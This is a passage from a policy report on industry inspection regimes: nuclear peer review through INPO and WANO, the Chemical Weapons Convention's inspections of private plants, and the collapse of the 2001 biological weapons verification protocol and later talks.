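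A full peer review brings about 18 to 25 specialists to a plant, including people who do the same jobs at other utilities. They study the plant's data beforehand and watch its staff at a busy time, such as a refuelling shutdown. On site they examine areas ranging from maintenance to fire protection, and they put control-room crews through simulated emergencies. They judge the plant against standards that often exceed legal requirements. The plant receives a list of weaknesses to correct and a grade from 1 (best) to 5. The team also briefs the utility's chief executive in person.

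A smaller team visits about halfway between full reviews, and INPO monitors performance data in the meantime. Plants can also see these data. A station like Oconee in South Carolina can compare its three reactors with each other, while its head office compares them with the whole industry, as INPO's Jeff Place explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

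The public never sees the reports, and INPO does not share the details of one plant's evaluation with other utilities. But INPO's president showed chief executives the grades of every utility by name at a closed meeting, according to the main study of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations is compulsory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of one large utility said there that he always knew what was happening at his two nuclear reactors, but knew less about his coal plants.

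The NRC receives some of INPO's data and general documents, and NRC staff can watch some evaluations if the utility agrees. If INPO discovers a breach of federal rules that a utility has not reported, it makes sure the NRC finds out. INPO defends its confidentiality by arguing that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if their comments could leak. That may well be true, but the confidentiality also means outsiders can't tell how strict INPO is.

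A bad grade also affects what a utility pays for insurance. Most of the industry insures its plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and INPO gives it the evaluation reports with the members' permission. If a member ignores its criticism, INPO can go to the chief executive, then to the board, and finally suspend the member. Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power and thinks far more highly of INPO than of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The NRC requires operators to carry insurance, so a suspended utility might be unable to keep its reactors running.

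### Why one accident threatens every operator

Rees's title refers to the belief that the worst nuclear utility's failures can harm all the others. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered expensive changes at plants across the United States. In 2011, Germany closed eight reactors within months of the Fukushima accident in Japan, though none of them had suffered a similar accident.

American operators are also liable for each other's accidents. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, each operator has to contribute, currently up to about $160 million per reactor. Devanney thinks this is why the industry created INPO, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, because in 1979 the limit was only $5 million per reactor. Utilities had much more to lose from new regulation, or from a public that no longer wanted nuclear power.

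This kind of self-regulation suited the American nuclear industry unusually well. The public tends to see all reactors as alike, and there were few enough chief executives to meet in one room. In 1979 most utilities also had regional monopolies, so they could share lessons without helping a competitor. Thousands of biological laboratories would find it much harder to pressure each other, and few people would want a hospital laboratory closed because of an accident at a university abroad. There are also few leading AI developers, but they compete directly with each other.

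Even in the nuclear industry, peer pressure has needed a regulator behind it. Rees recounts that INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC's power to close a plant.

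The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has no such regulator behind it. Operators founded it in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, to bring peer review to the rest of the world, including the Soviet bloc. It admits both private and state-owned operators. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, whose members include all the American utilities and state companies from China and Romania. Operators can join without their governments ratifying a treaty. But governments can still limit cooperation, and INPO says that US export controls have reduced what it shares with WANO.

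### What peer review missed in Japan

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the private utility that owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). In 2002 the Japanese government revealed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records for years, hiding signs of cracks in its reactors. The government learned this from a man who had inspected the reactors for General Electric, not from a peer review. He had written to the government in 2000, and officials had passed his name to TEPCO.

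In March 2011 a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. The parliamentary commission that investigated called the accident man-made in its 2012 report and found that TEPCO and the safety agency had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could knock out all power. TEPCO put off the necessary work, and the agency did not insist on it. The power companies lobbied against stricter rules that could have interrupted operations and weakened their position in lawsuits. The commission described the agency as captured by the companies: it was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, knew less about reactors than the companies did and usually gave way to them.

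WANO's reviewers were independent of that ministry, but at the time they concentrated on how staff ran and maintained a plant and largely took its design for granted. They did not usually examine the height of the sea defences or the decision to put emergency generators in basements. In October 2011 WANO's members agreed to add severe accidents and some design questions to the reviews, and to hold them at least every four years.

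INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's thick steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time. INPO started special reviews of this kind of corrosion the following year.

Peer review seems to work better on everyday operations. In 2016 INPO noticed that control-room staff were making more basic errors. It made more than 20 visits over the next two years to find out why, and reports a lasting improvement. American plants have become much more reliable since 1979, but the NRC was inspecting them throughout, so INPO can't take all the credit.

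Sea walls are more awkward for colleagues to bring up. A reviewer who calls one too low may be implying the same about other coastal plants, including the reviewer's own. The shared interest that makes operators monitor each other's habits can also give them a reason to avoid raising the problems that are most expensive to fix.

TEPCO would have found it harder to capture inspectors who worked for an international body and could go to court. But Euratom's inspectors look for missing nuclear material, and its members have left reactor safety to national regulators. The treaty also requires Euratom to help the nuclear industry grow, so it has a conflict of interest like the Japanese ministry's. If a European utility captured its national safety regulator today, experts from WANO and from other countries' regulators could criticise the plant, but no Commission inspector could shut it down.

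## How chemical weapons inspectors gained access to private plants

Euratom's inspectors can give orders to companies, but only in 27 countries that share a court. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, opens private industry to inspection across most of the world without such a court. Its 193 members have promised not to make chemical weapons, to destroy any they own, and to admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN member states that have not joined.

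Most of the plants the OPCW inspects have never had anything to do with weapons. But nerve agents are chemically related to common pesticides, so a government could make them with a private company's factory and ingredients.

### Which chemicals count

The convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Negotiators sorted them by toxicity, past use in war and commercial usefulness, according to the US government's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use. A state may keep at most one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 chemicals have modest commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ink solvent and the main ingredient of mustard gas. Schedule 3 chemicals are industrial staples such as phosgene, which killed thousands of soldiers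 in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals that are on none of the lists. The usual threshold is 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons. These plants are included because their equipment might be able to make a weapon, whatever they make now. Plants that produce only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

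### One plant, from declaration to report

Suppose a British company makes 300 tonnes a year of dimethyl methylphosphonate (DMMP), a flame retardant. DMMP is on Schedule 2 because it can also be used to make sarin.

Every member state must have a national authority to deal with the OPCW. Britain's is in the energy ministry, DESNZ, which gets its powers over companies from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. A company that handles DMMP tells the ministry how much it made, used and sold last year, and how much it expects to make next year. The ministry combines this with other companies' figures and sends the OPCW a declaration within 90 days of the end of the year. The forecast for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals must arrive at least 60 days before the new year begins, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Under the rules in FAS's *Annex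 on Implementation and Verification*, Britain must also declare national totals, with imports and exports for each partner country. The OPCW can then compare one country's declared exports with another's declared imports.

A plant that makes more than a tonne of DMMP a year must declare it, and one that makes more than 10 tonnes is open to inspection. If the OPCW picks a British plant, it gives the British government at least 48 hours' notice. Officials warn the company, meet the inspectors on arrival and escort them to the site. Company staff then have up to three hours to explain the plant, its safety rules and its commercial secrets.

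The inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours. They walk along the production line, compare the company's records with the British declaration, and look for equipment that the stated product does not need. They want to confirm that no DMMP has gone missing and that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical. If they want a sample, company staff normally take it while the inspectors watch.

Managed access protects the company's secrets during an inspection. Plant staff can remove papers, cover equipment and switch off screens. They can also insist that a test show only whether a listed chemical is present. The OPCW's portable instruments can run in a mode that reports only the chemicals in a sample that match the OPCW's database. After the first visit, Britain and the OPCW normally negotiate an agreement on how later inspections of the plant will work.

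The inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with the company and its escorts within a day of finishing. The British government receives their report within 10 days and can add comments before it goes to the OPCW's director-general. If the figures are inconsistent, the OPCW asks Britain to explain. As with the IAEA and Japan Nuclear Fuel, only the national government can punish the company.

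Most inspected companies face lighter requirements than this one. A plant in the fourth category gets five days' notice of a visit, which can last no more than 24 hours, and needs to declare its total output only as a broad range.

### How often inspectors come

In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 5,072 sites open to inspection in 80 countries. The 2025 inspection figures come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

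| Category | Declared sites, end of 2024 | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 130 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 200 |

The OPCW chooses Schedule 2 plants mainly by the risk they pose. It chooses Schedule 3 and fourth-category plants at random, weighting the draw to spread inspections across countries and to reflect what it knows about each plant. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would visit a Schedule 2 plant about every five years on average, and a fourth-category plant about every 32 years.

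The convention also caps how many Schedule 3 and fourth-category inspections a country must accept in a year. The cap is three plus 5% of its declared sites in those categories, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 such sites faces at most eight inspections a year. The limit of 20 applies above 340 sites, so the countries with the most sites can have the smallest share of them inspected.

The visits mostly turn up errors in paperwork. In 2024 the inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" about compliance. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and 108 led to requests for more information in declarations. Another three took inspectors to plants that weren't subject to inspection, because of errors in their declarations. Inspectors took and analysed samples on only six of the 200 visits.

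The declarations themselves are often late or inconsistent. Of the 102 states that reported on their past activities in 2024, 76 met the deadline, and only 72 met it in 2026 (OPCW, 2026). Trade figures are worse. For 567 of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals large enough to require declaration, the two countries' reports did not match. Differences in how countries count probably explain many of these discrepancies, but having so many would make a real diversion hard to spot.

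Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. It carried out only 80 in 2021, and plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In March 2026 the director-general warned that travel costs and poor security in several countries might prevent it from meeting even the 2026 target.

### How the industry came to support inspections

Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva during the 1980s, and verifying it without the chemical industry's help seemed nearly impossible. The industry had its own reasons to take part. Western companies had sold Iraq ingredients and equipment for the gas it used against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens. In early 1989, the press exposed a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, for helping Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta.

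In September 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra for governments and chemical companies from more than 60 countries. The industry representatives declared their opposition to chemical weapons and offered to help governments achieve a worldwide ban. Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan were also advising the negotiators in Geneva on how plants worked and which secrets needed protection.

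Trial inspections let negotiators and companies test the draft rules before governments had to sign them. More than a dozen governments ran trials at home, often at working commercial plants. The American trial took place in 1989 at an Akzo chemical plant in West Virginia. Companies learned what inspectors would want to see, and negotiators learned that much of the evidence would be in ordinary business records, which also contain many trade secrets. The final treaty includes an annex on confidentiality.

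The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the big American producers, supported the treaty throughout. It wanted to dissociate its members from poison gas, and it expected tighter export controls without a treaty. Taking part also let it influence the details.

By 1997, when the US Senate had to decide on ratification, the association had a more immediate commercial reason to support the treaty. The convention barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members from 2000, so if the United States stayed out, its companies would lose foreign customers to competitors in member states. The association estimated that this could reduce exports by up to $600 million a year. Opponents had argued that inspections would burden business and expose its secrets, but that was hard to sustain when the main trade association wanted the treaty. The Senate approved it by 74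 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

### What the United States held back

In October 1998, Congress passed a law to carry out the convention, but inspections of American commercial plants did not begin until 2000, three years after the convention took effect. The law and the Senate's conditions for ratification restrict inspections in several ways.

If a plant's owner refuses to let inspectors in, the US government must get a warrant. A routine inspection needs only an administrative warrant, for which the government mainly has to show that the OPCW chose the plant under the agreed rules. An inspection based on an accusation needs a criminal warrant and evidence of probable cause. The US Constitution protects businesses from unreasonable searches, so some such requirement was probably unavoidable.

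The other restrictions are harder to justify. At the end of 2024, the OPCW had 30 approved laboratories in 25 countries for analyzing environmental samples, partly so that no country has to trust another's chemists. But inspectors may not send samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories for analysis, so a disputed sample could go only to American laboratories.

The US president may also refuse any inspection that he or she decides could threaten national security interests, an exception the convention does not contain. A company can sue the US government for damages if an international inspector leaks its secrets, which protects businesses without limiting the inspectors' powers.

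### The inspection that nobody requests

The presidential veto matters most for challenge inspections, which are meant to find what declarations omit. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, declared or not, though managed access still applies. Wasil and colleagues explain that the accused state cannot refuse, and that the 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

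No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since 1997, and the OPCW's report on 2024 again records none. An accuser would have to reveal some of what it knows, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a challenge in return. The OPCW still trains for these inspections and reports to its members on its readiness, as in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

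Routine inspections leave a large gap because inspectors check sites that governments have declared, and a government that used a private plant to make weapons would presumably not say so.

### Who pays, now that the stockpiles are gone

States that own chemical weapons must pay to destroy them and reimburse the OPCW for verifying the work. Under similar rules, Japan pays to destroy the shells its army abandoned in China. But all members fund industry inspections through assessed contributions. The inspected companies pay no fee, though they bear the cost of their own records and staff time.

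The rule that possessors pay mattered most while the United States and Russia were destroying tens of thousands of tonnes of weapons. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants around the clock, and in the 2000s repayments totalled several million euros a year. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. For 2026 the OPCW (2025) expects repayments of only about €248,000 in a budget of €82.9 million.

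Losing this income did little direct harm, since most of the work it paid for had also ended, but the general membership now bears nearly all the remaining costs. Inspectors still spent 37% of their working days on chemical weapons in 2024, mainly because of abandoned Japanese munitions and special missions to places such as Syria. The 2026 budget sets aside €33.2 million for verification. That also covers weapons-related work, so the 210 planned industry inspections will cost less than about €158,000 each on average.

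The possessor-pays rule fails in Syria, where the government that took over after Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024 inherited an unknown quantity of undeclared weapons and says it has neither the money nor the expertise to deal with them. The OPCW agrees, so the work depends mainly on voluntary contributions. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). But the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, as Koblentz warned in October in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026).

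The regular budget was also a quarter short in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid, and the OPCW may have to pause destruction work in Syria (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The OPCW divides its costs by the UN scale of assessments, so the United States owes about 22%, or roughly €18 million a year. That is a small sum for Washington but about half the OPCW's verification budget.

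### Capture, or the price of access?

A critic could call this arrangement regulatory capture, because the industry helped write the rules and most plants get a one-day visit every few decades, almost always without a chemical test. The convention also reserves 16 of the Executive Council's 41 seats, as a rule, for the countries with the most significant chemical industries in their regions.

But the companies had something governments needed, and they did not get everything a captured regulator would have given them. The hypothetical DMMP producer must open its records to foreign inspectors for up to four days at two days' notice. The worst loophole, the presidential veto, protects government secrets more than commercial ones. Countries with large chemical industries have also recently asked for more inspections. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025)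 urged the organisation to restore the old total of 241 inspections, and the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed the plan to do so in 2027.

Governments therefore seem to have made these concessions in exchange for access, though they may have conceded too much on the fourth category of plants. Routine inspections have not exposed a weapons programme in a commercial plant, but this record can't settle the question. It could mean that companies obey the rules or that brief visits to declared sites would miss a violation.

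By January 2026 the OPCW had attributed six chemical attacks in Syria to Assad's government and one to the Islamic State group. Assad's government had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but it hid part of its programme and kept using chemical weapons. Inspectors still had difficulties under a cooperative government in Damascus. When they reached a military base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard.

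The industry's support also depended on conditions that other fields may lack. A few large companies dominated the American trade association and could afford the paperwork, and the ban on trade with non-members gave exporters a reason to lobby for ratification. American drug companies faced no comparable trade penalty under the Biological Weapons Convention, and they opposed inspections.

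## Why the 2001 plan to inspect biological laboratories failed

From 1995 to 2001, diplomats negotiated a protocol, or supplementary treaty, to give the Biological Weapons Convention compulsory declarations, inspectors and an organisation to employ them, like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

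### What the 1972 treaty bans

The convention forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins in types or quantities that peaceful or protective work can't justify. It also bans weapons designed to spread them. *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban*, a 2004 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the convention does not ban research. A vaccine maker and a weapons maker may grow the same strain of anthrax in the same kind of tank, so whether the work is legal depends mostly on its purpose.

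A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft. The convention's members held formal consultations, but these didn't settle the matter, and nobody investigated on site. Russia made the first formal complaint to the Council in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

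Since 1987 members have also been supposed to exchange annual declarations about their high-containment laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. By 2000 only 75 states had ever filed one.

Two admissions in the 1990s made the Biological Weapons Convention look inadequate. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme, and Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. The Soviet Union and Iraq had both signed the convention in 1972.

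### What the draft protocol required

The negotiators met in Geneva 24 times. The number of disputed passages in their text peaked at 3,200 in November 1998. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced the disputed passages with compromises of his own.

Under his text, each government would have declared its biodefence work every year, along with laboratories and plants that met certain criteria. The criteria mainly concerned high-level containment and work with listed pathogens, but they also covered vaccine factories. The entry for a company would have included its equipment, staff numbers, publications and transfers of dangerous organisms. Most ordinary microbiology laboratories would not have had to declare anything.

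The new organisation would have picked declared sites at random for "transparency visits", roughly a hundred a year worldwide. It could also have made a clarification visit if a declaration raised questions that the governments could not resolve by talking. The rules for managed access were nearly identical to those the American chemical industry had helped write for the chemical treaty.

A member could separately have requested an investigation at a suspect facility, or in the field after an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, an August 2000 paper by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, explains that the organisation's Executive Council would have had to vote for an investigation before it could proceed. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because an investigation goes ahead unless the council votes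 to stop it.

Only states would have been members, as in the IAEA and the OPCW, and drug companies would have dealt with the inspectors through their governments.

### Would inspectors have missed the cheats?

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that no amendment could fix the draft protocol. He said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put both national security and business information at risk (Mahley 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*).

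Mahley's main argument was that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that they changed too often for any list to stay accurate. Few plants make the ingredients of nerve agents, and they need recognisable equipment to handle corrosive chemicals, so an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. But breweries and vaccine makers use fermenters too, so an undeclared fermenter is not enough to raise suspicion. Mahley concluded that inspectors would see a random sample of an almost random sample, mostly in countries with large biotechnology industries and no weapons programme.

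The technology made inspection even harder. Ward (2004), the former deputy head of the American delegation, notes in *The BWC Protocol* that equipment in a single room could produce enough of an agent for a devastating attack. A government would not need a stockpile, since it could take over a legitimate plant and grow the agent within days. By 2001 a plant could clean its pipes in minutes, according to the Stimson Center's *House of Cards* (2001).

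Defenders of the draft mostly accepted that visits could not prove compliance, but argued that they would still deter cheating. Because inspectors might visit declared sites, a government planning to cheat would probably do so elsewhere. It would then lose the use of its best-equipped plants and have to build and staff secret ones, which spies and defectors might expose. Failing to declare a site that met the criteria would also be a violation, and other members could ask for an investigation. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the American decision a huge mistake.

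VERTIC, a London research group, claims in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011) that even a chance of detection below 5% can deter if checks are regular. If a site had a 5% chance of a visit each year, and inspectors would recognise a weapons programme half the time, the chance of exposure over ten years would be about 22%. That might worry a government with much to lose, but is unlikely to worry one that expects its allies on the Security Council to protect it.

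Mahley held the draft to a standard that the chemical treaty doesn't meet either. He praised that treaty for repeated visits to every relevant plant, but at its recent rate the OPCW visits most plants only once every few decades. His point about undeclared sites is harder to answer. Random visits could have made cheating at large declared plants risky, but they would have done little about a small laboratory that inspectors didn't know existed.

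Ward recalls that the Clinton administration also doubted that anyone could verify the ban, but backed a protocol because more openness might deter violations. The Bush administration, which took office in January 2001, wanted more than a possible deterrent.

### Would visits have exposed biodefence secrets?

The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks. Mahley argued that full declarations would show enemies where American defences were weak, while looser requirements would let a cheating state hide a weapons programme at sites it did not have to declare.

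Ten months earlier, the Pentagon had been much less worried. The House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001) records a hearing in September 2000 at which Susan Koch, a senior defence official, testified that American negotiating positions protected the programme adequately. By then, Pentagon sites had been through 270 visits, inspections and monitoring shifts under the chemical treaty, and to the best of her department's knowledge, none had disclosed anything sensitive. She expected biological visits to be shorter, fewer and less intrusive than the chemical ones.

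Some of the secret work was also likely to arouse suspicion. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American researchers had built a small bomb for spreading germs, which the government described as defensive. A former arms control official told the paper that the world would suspect a secret violation. Inspectors might well have had the same suspicion, which gave the government a reason to oppose inspections that everyone else had reason to want.

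Germany has since shown that a military laboratory can receive foreign visitors. In August 2016 it invited experts from other member states and from non-governmental organisations to its military microbiology institute in Munich, according to UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024). But Germany chose the site, the date and the programme, so a random visit to a larger and more secretive American laboratory would be a tougher test.

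### What the drug companies objected to

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main trade association of American drug companies, accepted parts of the protocol. In the August 2000 paper, its representatives and a group from the Federation of American Scientists agreed to support annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations. They disagreed about routine visits. The scientists considered these essential, while PhRMA thought their value too small to justify the risk to a company's trade secrets and reputation.

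A company's secret may be a single strain of bacteria that represents a large part of its investment, and a thief could carry it off in a tube. Mahley added that the size of a production line reveals how much a company expects to sell, and that the layout shows how it keeps costs down. Covering everything up during an inspection would also be risky, because a competitor could ask what the company was hiding.

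PhRMA wanted site managers, not government officials, to decide what inspectors could see. It also wanted companies to approve their own declarations before the government submitted them, and to comment on proposed inspectors. The Federation's group supported these demands. PhRMA declined to testify when Congress held its hearing the next month.

Trials could have settled much of this, as they had for the chemical industry, but the few that governments held gave conflicting results. VERTIC reports that two American trials, in 1995 and 1996, found that loss of information was a problem, while British trials found that managed access could deal with it. In 1999 Congress passed a law requiring more trials at companies, universities and government sites. According to CSIS, both the Clinton and Bush administrations ignored it.

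Companies already accepted inspectors with much greater powers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can arrive at a drug plant unannounced, go through its records and stay as long as it likes. This weakens the claim that a two-day visit would be intolerable but doesn't refute it, because FDA inspectors work for the company's own government, while international inspectors might come from a country with a rival industry.

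### The experts who wanted tougher inspections

Amy Smithson, then at the Stimson Center in Washington, brought together 35 experts from universities, research institutes, drug and biotechnology companies and defence contractors, as well as former inspectors. They met in separate groups and devised their own monitoring methods. Stimson's report *The Pivotal Importance of a Technically Sound BWC Monitoring Protocol* warns that a hasty protocol with untested methods could weaken the ban on biological weapons, and calls for field trials first.

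The industry group thought inspections could work. Its members had spent decades running laboratories and plants, and they expected skilled inspectors to notice when a site's equipment, supplies or records did not fit its stated business. But when Smithson showed them the official draft, they gave it a "D" because it allowed too few inspectors too little time at a large plant. Inspectors working under those limits probably could not have determined whether a company was honest.

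CSIS, where Smithson continued the project, compared the two plans:

| | 2001 draft protocol | Industry experts' plan |
|---|---|---|
| Information declared in advance | Extensive | Minimal |
| Notice of visit | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Inspectors | 4 | 6 to 8 |
| Time on site | 2 days | About 5 days, more if needed |
| First tour of the site | 2 hours | At least a day |

The experts would also have narrowed the list of development laboratories to those that worked with a listed pathogen and had grown at least 10 trillion cells of it in total, roughly the contents of a 10-litre fermenter. Counting the total would stop a laboratory from avoiding inspection by growing many small batches. But the experts wanted to include food, enzyme and agricultural companies with the same capabilities, so the list would still have been long.

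They knew this would be hard. One of them, Will Carpenter, had represented the American chemical industry in the earlier treaty talks. If monitoring nuclear weapons had a difficulty of 1, he said, chemical weapons would be 10 to 100 and biological weapons 100 to 1,000.

These scientists did not speak for their employers, and nobody has tested their plan in the trials they designed. Their view still undermines the American government's argument that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful information, because they ran the kind of plants that would be inspected.

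### A state programme in civilian institutes

The Soviet government committed the worst violation on record, although the debate about drug companies can give the impression that private laboratories were the main problem. The Soviet programme employed more than 65,000 people at over 50 facilities, according to defectors cited by CSIS. A large part of it belonged to Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that the government set up in the early 1970s, soon after it signed the convention.

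Biopreparat was officially a civilian organisation, made up of the kind of scattered research institutes and drug factories found in any country with a modern health service. It made vaccines and other medicines, but its institutes also adapted plague, anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons, on the military's orders and with its money. One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could produce anthrax by the tonne in wartime.

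Outsiders learned of the programme mainly from people who left it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. British and American experts toured several institutes in January 1991 and saw equipment their hosts could not convincingly explain. After Yeltsin's admission, the three governments agreed on further visits to each other's sites, but the arrangement broke down in 1994. Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

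A regime aimed at private laboratories would have asked the Soviet government to report on Biopreparat, the government's own biological weapons program. The official who filled in the form would have either been part of the deception or not known about it.

We can infer little about where the greatest danger lies from the number of private laboratories. An institution concerned with accidents and thefts at university laboratories would have to reach thousands of them. To find a programme like Biopreparat, an institution would need access to government sites and a way to act on intelligence that the host government disputes. Visits to factories could help, as they did in 1991, but those visitors went there because a defector had told them where to look.

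### Would the protocol have failed anyway?

Many delegations blamed the United States for the collapse. Ward thinks the talks were doomed from the start, because the members had agreed in 1994 to negotiate about incompatible things and every decision needed consensus.

Russia wanted the protocol to define biological weapons and set the quantity of each pathogen that a laboratory could legitimately hold. Ward suspected that Russia wanted legal cover for illegal work. Russia also proposed to bar evidence from defectors, such as those who had exposed Biopreparat. Both Russia and China opposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks, and Pakistan wanted a right to refuse any investigation on grounds of national security.

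Developing countries had a different complaint, about export controls. The convention promises its members the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, but Western governments restrict exports through the Australia Group, an informal club of supplier states. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to abolish such arrangements through the protocol. Under other proposals, technical assistance visits could have replaced some random inspections, and in some years all of them.

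Ward took part in the talks and has an interest in spreading the blame. Countries had made similar demands late in the chemical weapons negotiations and eventually signed. After the American announcement, Iran said it was ready to negotiate on the chairman's text, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. But Iran had asked for references to commercial secrets to be removed, and in May it had joined China and Pakistan in calling for a return to the older draft. An agreement in 2001 was unlikely even without the American rejection, but because of it the other governments never had to show whether they would compromise.

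In December 2001 the United States went further and proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The review conference adjourned for a year, and the members then agreed only to hold annual meetings on subjects such as national laws and disease surveillance. The Obama administration also declined to revive the protocol.

The American drug industry had little reason to lobby for the protocol because it faced no trade ban like the one that had worried chemical exporters. NTI, an American non-profit organisation, explains that the United States also could not demand inspections in Russia or Iran without accepting them at home. Most of the relevant companies were in the United States.

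### The talks since 2022

A review conference in 2022 put verification back on the agenda. It set up a working group to consider seven subjects, including compliance, national laws and finance, and to report before the next review conference in 2027. The 2022 conference also asked for two new bodies, one to follow scientific developments and one to help developing countries with peaceful biology. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system.

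The working group failed to agree on a final report in December 2025 and made only modest progress in February 2026. By the end of its August session, delegations had formally or informally agreed to 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). All of this agreement is provisional, so a dispute over the rest can still block the whole report.

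CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. Russia has pressed for declarations about military laboratories abroad, which is aimed at the United States. Importing and exporting countries are still arguing about sanctions and export licences, much as they did in 2001.

In August, the United States also raised questions about references to "legally binding" verification, despite the president's promise to enforce the treaty. It objected to letting donors other than member states pay into the fund for developing countries, a position that would exclude the European Union. Everyone else who spoke on this favoured a wider pool of donors, and the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not.

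Even complete success would not produce an inspectorate, because on verification the draft report proposes only another working group, open to all members, to discuss what verification might cover and whether it could be legally binding.

For now the convention relies on its Implementation Support Unit in Geneva. The unit started with three staff in 2006, and the 2022 conference added a fourth post. The unit organises meetings and collects the annual declarations, but has no power to check them. A little over 100 of the nearly 190 members now file one.

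The convention costs its members roughly $2 million a year, including meetings, which is a few per cent of the OPCW's budget. Members divide this cost using a version of the UN scale. Some pay late or not at all, and by 2018 the arrears threatened the meetings and the unit's staff contracts. In response, members created a reserve fund from voluntary contributions. India has complained that the planned fund for developing countries was originally to come from assessed contributions but will now also depend on voluntary ones.

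The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, and delegates have until 11 December to agree. António Guterres warned them in a video address that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe from which the world never recovers, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

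## Screening DNA orders at the supplier instead of the laboratory

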